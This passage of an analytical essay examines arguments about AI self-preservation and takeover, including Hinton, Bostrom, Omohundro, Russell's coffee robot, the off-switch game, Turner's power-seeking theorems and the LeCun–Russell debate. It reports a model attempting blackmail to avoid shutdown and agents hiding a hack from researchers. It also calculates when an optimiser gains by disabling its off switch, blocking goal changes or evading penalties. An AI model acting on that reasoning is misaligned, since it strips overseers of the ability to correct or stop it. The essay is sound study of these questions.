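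He gave the other two explanations in an interview that same month, published as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). One, which he also gave Gefter, was that survival is a subgoal, an instrumental goal that an agent works out for itself. An agent must be able to form subgoals to be useful. To get from Switzerland to North America, for example, it must first get to an airport. He thinks gaining power is another subgoal that helps with almost anything. He began to say that language models would acquire a self-preservation instinct and then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." The other explanation was that models imitate people. He said that a model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off had learned to do so "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet".

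These explanations lead to different predictions. An agent with a human wish to live would want to go on living after its job is done. An agent that tries to survive only so it can complete a task has no reason to keep running once the task is finished, and should switch itself off if the task requires it. A model that imitates its training text might resist shutdown when its situation resembles a thriller and comply when it resembles an office memo. Only the phrase "like we do" is plainly anthropomorphic, and Hinton's argument doesn't depend on it.

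Hinton has since relied more on subgoals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI that people ask to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Pinker says much the same about intelligent machines and their instructions. But Hinton thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done". He also cited the hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents, instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, cooperated and hid their actions from the researchers. The hack is much stronger evidence of deception than the Taskrabbit test, and it doesn't require the agents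 to fear death either.

By October 2026, Hinton was telling the Guardian that humanity had only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" it was creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This fits badly with "like we do", since we shouldn't guess an alien's motives from our own. His other favourite comparison is with a cute tiger cub, which people should worry about unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. That's reasonable advice about uncertainty, but we know to worry about tiger cubs because natural selection made adult tigers predators, and Pinker's point is that nothing similar has happened to AI.

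### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed a remedy that sounds anthropomorphic. He expects attempts to keep AI submissive to fail once it is much smarter than people, Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He wants developers to give it "maternal instincts" instead, so that it still cares about people when they can no longer control it. He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

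Hinton's proposal isn't anthropomorphic in the relevant sense, because he doesn't predict that AI will have maternal feelings. He fears that it won't, and wants someone to build them in. Still, the example comes from biology and may not transfer to machines. A human mother's attachment has a long evolutionary history, and Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their babies. The example shows that a clever being can serve a less clever one if it has the right motive, but not how to produce that motive in a machine, which Hinton admits he doesn't know how to do.

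He did argue that the motive would last. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to remove the instinct "because they don't want us to die". This is the subgoal argument applied to a motive that protects people. An agent that cares about people has a reason to keep caring, since it might otherwise let them come to harm. By October 2026 he seemed less confident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) relays a report that he questioned whether developers could make such a disposition last in a system that can rewrite its own code.

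Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, because nobody should be asked to give up human dignity. She has a point about Hinton's analogy, since babies are cared for but don't decide where the family lives. An AI that looked after people in this way would have decisive control over their future. That would count as a takeover, though a much kinder one than most, unless people had agreed to the arrangement.

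### Gorillas

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) contains one of the best-known analogies in the field. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. Russell calls the question of whether humans could keep their autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines the "gorilla problem".

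This analogy is mostly about capability. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but its strength doesn't protect it from people with rifles, chainsaws and governments. As with Torres's ants, people don't need to hate gorillas to clear their forest for farms and mines. The analogy therefore supports the claim that if machines become much more capable than people and have goals that conflict with what people need, people will depend on the machines' restraint.

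The gorilla analogy doesn't show that machines would want what humans want. Humans compete with gorillas for land because humans are animals that eat, breed and spread, and an AI might have no use for a forest. Humans also protect gorillas for human reasons. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s, partly because people find them moving and will pay to see them. An AI without human feelings might lack both our reasons for destroying gorillas and our reasons for saving them.

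Gorillas also didn't design humans, test them or have a way to switch them off. People have these advantages with AI, and Russell's book is largely about how to use them.

### A second species

The AI researcher Richard Ngo turned a similar comparison into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Ngo feared that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument has four steps:

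1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. Developing such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The first and last steps are about capability, and the second and third are about goals. None of them involves fear, pride or a wish to dominate, so a critic who answers that machines have no testosterone hasn't addressed the argument. The critic would do better to challenge the second and third steps, which are both reasonable to doubt.

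The word "species" is the weak part. It suggests something that breeds, which leaves it open to Fix's reply that computers can't. It also suggests that the AIs would all be on one side. People tend to imagine "them" against "us" because human groups so often behave that way, but even humans rarely unite as a species. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies who had their own quarrels with it. Different companies' AIs might likewise have conflicting goals and side with different people. A thousand instances of the same model, by contrast, might cooperate very well if they all had the same goal, even without any loyalty to their kind.

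### Workers who take revenge

The third analogy compares AI systems to exploited workers. In this argument, AI systems will turn on us because they work all day without pay, and people who are treated like that become resentful and sometimes rise up.

Workers who do everything essential can bring a society to a halt, and people who hand all their essential work to AI would give it the same leverage. But the analogy assumes that a sense of injustice would make the machines use that leverage, and doing unpaid work does not by itself produce one. Čapek seems to have recognized this problem, since his Robots start to rebel only after Dr. Gall makes some of them more human.

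Revenge is an especially odd thing to expect from an optimiser. An optimiser might threaten to retaliate if the threat would change how people behaved. People often want revenge most when it can no longer achieve anything, but an optimiser would then have no reason to use resources on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but they reject the argument that it would do so out of humanlike emotions. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that this argument assumes such emotions without justifying the assumption, and that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. They expect an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect, or as a step towards something else.

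If AI were going to rebel out of resentment, people could protect themselves by paying it, thanking it and giving it time off. This would not help against an AI that had no grievance. There may be other reasons to treat AI well. A model trained on human writing might imitate resentment, but that would be a separate argument.

### Kasparov and the machine

Yudkowsky and Soares are just as critical of mechanomorphism, including when it supports their conclusion. They reject the story in which an AI carries on with its task until it has wiped out humanity, never realising that people wanted something else. They argue that an AI that was good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. They also point out that people can make both mistakes at once, as in the idea behind *The Matrix* that cold, logical machines would be disgusted by human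 emotion, when disgust is itself an emotion.

Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought that chess took intuition and imagination, and that a machine would always remain a tool.

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate gain, which Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that a computer couldn't see the long-term consequences of a change in pawn structure. He lost that game but won the match, which he attributed largely to giving the computer no concrete goal to calculate towards. He concluded that he had a few years left, but he lost the rematch in 1997.

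Deep Blue scored positions fairly crudely and lacked a grandmaster's intuition, but it examined more than a hundred million positions a second, which let it search deep enough to find the consequences of a weak pawn structure. It also had no love of chess or desire to win, whereas a rising human player who lost those feelings would probably stop improving. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov's mistake was to imagine a chess machine as a human player with the inspired parts missing, which they compare to expecting a robot arm to fail because it contains no blood. They regard mechanomorphism as a form of anthropomorphism because it assumes that a mind has to work like ours to work at all.

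The example is a good answer to the claim that a machine can't do something because it lacks the feeling or faculty that people use to do it. It is much weaker as evidence about takeover, because chess has fixed rules, complete information and an exact definition of winning, which IBM's engineers wrote into the program. Deep Blue didn't have to form its own goals or stop anyone from unplugging it. People have also overestimated machines. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

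### Whether human analogies are worth using anyway

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues that the public should picture dangerous AI as a kind of person, though its author holds the view only weakly. The essay lists what people fear in a dangerous AI, including awareness of its situation, strong goals, general competence, unpredictability and deceptiveness. Humans have all of these traits, and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities. People who imagine an AI as a person, rather than as a piece of office software, will at least expect it to have plans and perhaps to hide them.

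The author doesn't want people to take the analogy too far. Most humans are fairly harmless, but the author warns that it would be dangerous to expect the same of an AI that behaves similarly, because AI lacks humans' innate social instincts. The author suggests telling people that AI will be more like us in having goals and solving problems independently, "but missing our prosocial instincts". The author also hopes that humanlike assistants and companions will spread quickly, while the models behind them are still too weak to take over, so that their strange behaviour alarms the public in time. Campaigners for AI rights might then become allies, since people who don't want to enslave a new species may also not want to build one that could take over.

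A reader replied that some people have already fallen in love with their chatbots, and that love is blind. The author answered that some people would be blinded and others alarmed, and that the overall effect was hard to predict. The answer is honest, but such an uncertain effect is a shaky basis for speeding up a technology that the author considers very dangerous.

The human analogy helps answer someone who says that nothing people build from ordinary matter could form plans and deceive others, or that such a thing would be harmless, because humans are made of ordinary matter and can plan and deceive. But it is a bad way to judge how likely a takeover is. It would worry people whether or not they had reason to worry, so its persuasiveness is not evidence about the risk.

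The suggested message also resembles Kasparov's mistake. It describes an AI as a human with one part removed, and leaves the listener to assume that the rest is still there, including spite, ambition and the fear of death. If language models are humanlike in some of these ways, as the essay also claims, researchers can test for each trait and have less need for the analogy.

A vivid story can also backfire when someone checks it. Gefter read the transcripts behind Harari's and Hinton's stories, talked to experts, and concluded that there was no reason to fear AIs tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to. The exaggeration in the two stories made that conclusion much easier to reach, but it doesn't justify it, and the stories didn't justify the original alarm either.

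## The case that an optimiser needs no human drives to be dangerous

Nobody thinks a chess program fears death, so it is a good test of whether a machine without human drives could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used that test in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of the short talk that went with the paper, he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, which is close to the worst outcome for that goal. Omohundro concluded that a powerful enough chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is unfortunate because the argument is supposed to work without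 human drives.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He later wrote, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning and explain it to friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom accepts the idea but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most have a reason to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

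The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system can be very intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. Such a system picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
3. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually serve it better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
4. So it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, and to take resources that people are using.
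5. If it is capable enough, it succeeds.

None of these steps mentions evolution, so facts about primates can't refute them. They could still be wrong for other reasons.

Omohundro also argued that AI systems would turn into optimisers even if they didn't start out that way. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you'll drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by your own standards. Omohundro thought that an AI able to modify itself would find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Bostrom is less sure. He points out that someone with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but loses very little if they never bet, and that making beliefs consistent takes effort.

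### Intelligence and final goals

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued against projecting human motives onto machines. He recalled old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought of her attractiveness as a fact about her, and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive.

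Bostrom quotes this passage and argues that an AI's motives could be even less human than the alien's. The alien evolved, so it probably cares about food, injury and perhaps its young. An AI needn't care about any of them. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

Bostrom explains the orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. He argues that nearly every point on it represents an agent that could in principle exist. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

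"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and doesn't include wisdom. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, an AI might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them.

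The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom says it doesn't make any particular goal easy to install. He did add that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That guess now looks wrong, at least for language models. Developers can train a model to talk like a considerate person, but they have no reliable way to give it a single exact goal.

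### Five goals that help with most others

If final goals could be almost anything, we might expect to have no idea what a very intelligent AI would do. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is his reason for thinking we'd have some idea. It holds that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He gives five examples, and attaches exceptions to them:

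| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists next year can still work on its goal next year. | The work is finished, or an exact copy can carry on with it. |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | A future version with a different goal would work on something else. | Others will make deals only with an agent that has adopted a goal they trust, or storing the goal costs too much. |
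| Improving its own thinking | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions. | The improvement costs more than it brings in, or the agent can rely on an expert. |
| Better technology | Better tools get more out of the same materials and energy. | The technology costs more to develop and learn than it saves. |
| Acquiring resources | Almost any project needs matter, energy, space or computing power. | The agent can't turn the extra resources into anything useful, or strong rivals already hold them. |

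The exceptions matter. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests the part of its brain it has little further use for.

Keeping the same goal is in some ways more basic than staying alive. A program can move to another computer or run as many identical copies, so it may have no reason to protect any one of them, but it does have reason to make sure that something, somewhere, is working on its goal. Bostrom says that preserving the goal might be a key part of what survival means for such agents. This fits the earlier difficulty of saying whether a language model's "survival" means that of the instance, the weights or the goal.

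Omohundro credits one of his exceptions to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. In a conflict, an agent might give itself a real wish to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and then let its opponents see the change. They would have more reason to leave it alone than if it were bluffing. So an optimiser with no interest in revenge might have a reason to acquire one, and that reason doesn't depend on resentment.

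An optimiser could endanger people by seeking resources. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) starts from the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more of them usually allow a better outcome. *But why would the AI kill us?* responds to the suggestion that an indifferent AI might leave us alone. It quotes a line from Yudkowsky that people in the field still repeat: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it could use your atoms for something else. The essay adds that the biosphere contains a lot of energy.

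An AI with a small goal might still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps going if using resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. If another check has even a small downside, the AI stops once removing its remaining doubt is worth less than that. An AI that is 99.99% sure it has finished, and scores success at 1, gains at most 0.0001 by continuing.

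### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell's version of the self-preservation argument is the best known. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript of a 2019 argument on Facebook, includes his earlier remark that if you tell a machine to fetch the coffee, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead."

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a robot gets a score of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There's a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable its off switch first, but the effort costs 0.02. Its options are then worth:

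- leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

As an optimiser, the robot disables the switch even though it places no value on its own existence and has no feelings about the person who might turn it off. The two numbers would be the same even if it were the sort of machine that Di Paolo says cares about nothing.

More generally, suppose the chance of shutdown is *p*, the value of what shutdown would prevent is *V*, and disabling the switch takes effort worth *c*. The robot disables the switch when *c* is less than *p* × *V*, which is 0.10 here. If the switch sits behind a steel plate that takes 0.15 worth of effort to remove, disabling it is worth 0.85 and leaving it alone is worth 0.90, so the robot goes to get the coffee without disabling it.

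This also helps answer Melanie Mitchell's objection that a person you send for coffee doesn't first secure their own survival. The chance of dying on a coffee run is usually so small that few precautions are worth the trouble. But people do look before they cross the road, because looking takes little effort and cars are dangerous.

The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. Suppose the robot fails to disable the switch 15% of the time, and its alarmed owner then always switches it off. Trying to disable the switch is now worth 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83, so the robot is better off leaving it alone. A weak AI surrounded by watchful people might therefore behave very well, but its reasons for doing so would disappear if it got better at disabling switches. Bostrom similarly warns that an AI that only wants digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this yields more digits, and stop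 as soon as it expects to get more by getting rid of the people.

The switch matters more when the task is longer. If the robot has 1,000 coffees to deliver and faces a 10% risk of shutdown before the first, the switch reduces the expected number of deliveries by 100. Disabling it would be worthwhile if doing so sacrificed fewer than 100 coffees, and a steel plate would not be enough to deter the robot. A robot reprogrammed to deliver tea delivers no coffee, so a 10% chance of new instructions is as bad for the original goal as a 10% chance of shutdown.

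Designers can deter the robot from tampering with the switch by subtracting, say, 0.5 whenever it does so. But the robot still loses 0.10 to the chance of shutdown, so it still has a reason to look for a way to avoid shutdown that doesn't count as tampering, such as locking the kitchen door behind it. Whether the designers can think of everything the robot might try is a practical question, and it's harder if the robot is smarter than they are.

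### A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The coffee robot shows why an optimiser might not let them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which an optimiser would let people switch it off.

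Their robot isn't trying to maximise coffee. It is trying to maximise whatever its owner values, and it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind, which is worth some amount *U* to the owner. The owner knows *U* and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields *U*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the owner can either allow it, which yields *U*, or switch the robot off, which yields 0

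Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to the action being worth 1 to the owner and a 30% chance to it being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the robot waits, a rational owner allows the action when it's good and presses the switch when it's bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The robot therefore waits, and it leaves the switch alone because the owner's decision to press it would be useful evidence that the action is bad.

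Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and π(*U*) is the probability that the owner allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two options. In the example Δ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. They prove that Δ is never negative if the owner is rational, and that it's positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

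But owners make mistakes. If the owner presses the wrong button a fraction *e* of the time, waiting in the example is worth 0.7 − *e*, and the robot waits only if *e* is below 0.3. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it waits only if the owner errs less than 1% of the time. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the robot defers as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. That's often what we'd want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly sure of itself won't let adults switch it off either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks the model, notes the same weakness.

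Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a loophole. In their game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the owner's decision. If it could learn another way, it might disable the switch, find out what the owner wants, and then decide for itself.

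The more basic limitation is that the robot already has the right final goal, which is to do what's best for its owner. Uncertainty won't make a paperclip maximiser defer to anyone. If it isn't sure how many paperclips a plan will yield, it may ask an expert, but it has no reason to care whether the expert likes the plan. The game refutes the claim that every optimiser must resist shutdown, because it shows that a competent one can have good reason to accept it, but it doesn't show how to build such an optimiser.

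### What "most goals" means

Russell went too far when he said that a machine will preserve itself if you give it "any goal whatsoever". A robot whose goal is to be switched off by noon is an exception. Bostrom limits his thesis to many agents and a wide range of goals, but he doesn't explain how to count them.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed a way to find out whether the worry about AI seeking power was just anthropomorphism, as LeCun and Zador, among others, had suggested. Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much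 reward as possible.

Imagine a robot at a fork. One way leads to shutdown, where it stays for ever. The other leads to a corridor, from which it can settle permanently in either the kitchen or the library. The robot cares about its average reward over a very long time, so the moment it spends in the corridor doesn't matter. We don't know its reward function, so we draw a random reward for each of the three final states, independently and from the same distribution.

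Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest number. Two of them require the robot to stay on, so staying on is best for two thirds of reward functions and shutdown for one third. If there were nine rooms to settle in, staying on would be best for nine tenths. None of the reward functions gives any points for survival itself, and staying on is more often best only because it leads to more places.

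The theorems don't actually need random draws. Take a particular reward function that favours shutdown:

- shutdown 0.9, kitchen 0.5, library 0.2

There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three states. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in two of them and a room gets it in the other four, so four of the six favour staying on. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an option when this kind of comparison favours it for every possible set of starting numbers.

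Their result about shutdown starts with a proof that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward won't end up staying for ever in any given state, as long as it can reach others where it could stay. For example, a robot probably won't stay for ever in the exact centre of a room, though it may pass through. But a robot can't leave shutdown, so if it's going to end up anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown completely.

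Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In their example, the player will die if they go left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. If we keep the ghosts and the maze but replace the usual scoring with arbitrary reward functions, most of them still favour not going left.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward an agent could get from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4. This definition doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In one case the researchers construct, the move that gives an agent more power is the best move for only a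 third of reward functions, because for the others it's a detour.

The theorems are a good answer to the charge that power-seeking is purely a human trait that people read into machines, but they are much weaker as a forecast. Two thirds of possible reward functions is not two thirds of AI systems, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that their results cover only optimal policies, while trained systems are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since criticised how people use the theorems. In a 2023 note added to his blog post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

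### The argument on Facebook

LeCun posted *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook when Scientific American published it in 2019. A commenter objected that people who worry about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal, not that intelligence produces a lust for power. The commenter added that they had never seen LeCun address this argument.

In Russell's version of the coffee example, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some chance, "however small", of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button, even with "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct". Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, which is right if pressing the button has no downside for the robot, as is evidently the case in his model. If it had any downside,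 a small enough chance of shutdown wouldn't justify pressing it.

LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He said the argument would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He had five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off.
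2. Only very stupid people would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only incompetent people would leave themselves no way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is subject to physics and vulnerable to attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
5. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

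His point about the delivered coffee is correct, and people on the other side too often ignore it. A task with a clear end gives an AI much less reason to resist shutdown than a task without one. But the AI still has a reason to resist until it delivers the coffee, and many of the jobs that companies want AI to do, like running a business or defending a network, don't end.

LeCun said that machines would be much easier to control than humans because we can modify their objectives directly. That's true if the machine allows the change or can't prevent it. But keeping its goal unchanged is one of Bostrom's convergent goals, so a capable optimiser has the same reason to block an update as to block a shutdown. LeCun didn't address this problem with the plan to correct the objective later.

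Zador disputed the claim that killing people would be the robot's best plan. If the robot isn't omnipotent, people will retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed. If it is omnipotent, it has countless other ways to be safe, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The point about retaliation is good, because the robot would have to weigh that risk against the benefits of the plan. The force field is not reassuring, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador gave a decent argument against extinction, but the alternative he accepted is close to a takeover.

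LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise solitary animals like orangutans would try to dominate. That may be true of animals, which have hardwired fears and appetites and don't plan very far ahead, but it isn't true of optimisers in general. The coffee robot has exactly as much reason to stay on as it has to deliver the coffee, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. For a big enough goal, that reason could outweigh everything else.

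In the same exchange, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, when bad effects appeared, and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this made his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed a problem and fixed it. Both were right about what happened, but a feed-ranking algorithm can't detect that engineers plan to change it, so it can't interfere. The example shows that competent companies can choose bad objectives, but not whether they could replace the objective of a system that could resist the change.

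Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. In his own summary, LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective and that people must be able to update it. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system with a bad objective, no way to change it, and enough power to threaten humanity.

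By the end, the dispute was mostly about engineers and institutions. LeCun expected them to add safeguards as routinely as carmakers add brakes. Russell thought the normal way of building AI, fixing an objective and optimising it, would get more dangerous as the systems improved. He wanted machines that are uncertain about their objectives instead. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner mostly sided with Russell and Bengio but wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and that the thread could disorient a newcomer.

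One of LeCun's arguments is out of date. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until there was a visible path to building one, the participants in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now sell AI agents that work unattended for hours.

### What the argument assumes

A kitchen robot that disables its own off switch is still far from an AI takeover. The argument that one could lead to the other holds only if four things are true of some real system.

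The optimiser needs a goal about outcomes, at least some of them in the future. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a final goal "that extends some way into the future". A system that only tries to give the best answer to the current question gains nothing by being on tomorrow. The theorems of Turner and colleagues support the same conclusion. If the robot at the fork maximises only its next reward, it compares shutdown with the corridor, and the two are equally likely to be better, so staying on no longer has an advantage.

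The system must also be able to plan ahead: it has to represent that people might switch it off, predict that this would prevent the outcome it is pursuing, and find a way to avoid it. A heat-seeking missile pursues its target without representing the people who made it, so it can't plan around them.

The most popular versions of the argument pass over capability too quickly. An AI has a reason to gain power only if the power is worth the effort and risk of getting it, and an AI much weaker than humanity would face great risks in fighting it. It might instead get resources by working, as most people do, or by trading or asking for them. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion, that an AI would go on acquiring resources across the universe, is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says that an agent without the technology to use extra resources, or with competitors as powerful as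 itself, might often not bother to acquire them. Turner and colleagues write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" agents that seek power tend to disempower others. The argument therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage an AI could gain, which we can't determine by reasoning about its goals.

Finally, the argument requires that nothing in the system overrides the incentive. It has included this exception since Omohundro wrote "unless explicitly counteracted". The limit could be a heavy penalty, a rule that the system never weighs against its goal, or a goal of doing what its owner wants. Omohundro predicted that a self-improving AI would treat barriers as "problems to solve", and that if its designers made it feel revulsion at rewriting its own code, it might build another agent to do the rewriting. That's plausible for external barriers and for aversions as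 narrow as that one, but less plausible for a limit that is part of the system's goal. A robot that scored every way of getting around its owner at minus a million would have no reason to look for one, but its designers would first have to define "getting around its owner" well enough to cover the locked kitchen door.

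## Objections to treating AI as an optimiser

Melanie Mitchell objects that the coffee argument rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. She told Quanta Magazine that people who fetch coffee don't start by accumulating all the resources in the world. She calls the idea that a rational agent would do so, which many find obvious, "an assumption about the way intelligence works that isn't really correct."

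Mitchell's example counts against the claim that every intelligent system would fetch coffee the way Russell's robot does, because humans are the most intelligent agents we know and they don't. But the person in her example wants many things besides coffee, such as keeping their friends, staying out of prison and getting back to work. An AI might have similar wants, though assuming so without further argument is anthropomorphism, the same mistake critics find in stories about power-hungry robots. Language models may have picked up some human common sense from human writing, but that would result from how people train them and wouldn't follow from their intelligence.

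Mitchell also mentions Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Nobody worries that Sora will seize resources to finish a video, and she thinks people worry about chatbots because chatbots use language so well. That's probably part of the explanation, but a chatbot in a harness can also act, look at the result and try something else. This would be a reason to treat it differently from Sora even if it produced no language.

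### The corporation as a model

In an article that Mitchell likes, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that big corporations pursue a single goal, increasing shareholder value, regardless of the consequences. He wrote in The New Yorker that capitalism will do "whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". On this view, people who fear optimisers have based their idea of a mind on the companies around them.

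Even if Chiang is right about where the fear comes from, the fear could still be justified. His comparison of AI to corporations arguably supports it. A corporation has no hormones and no fear of death, yet tobacco companies fought regulators for decades. The main weakness of this reply is that corporations consist of people, who bring their own ambition and fear of losing their jobs.

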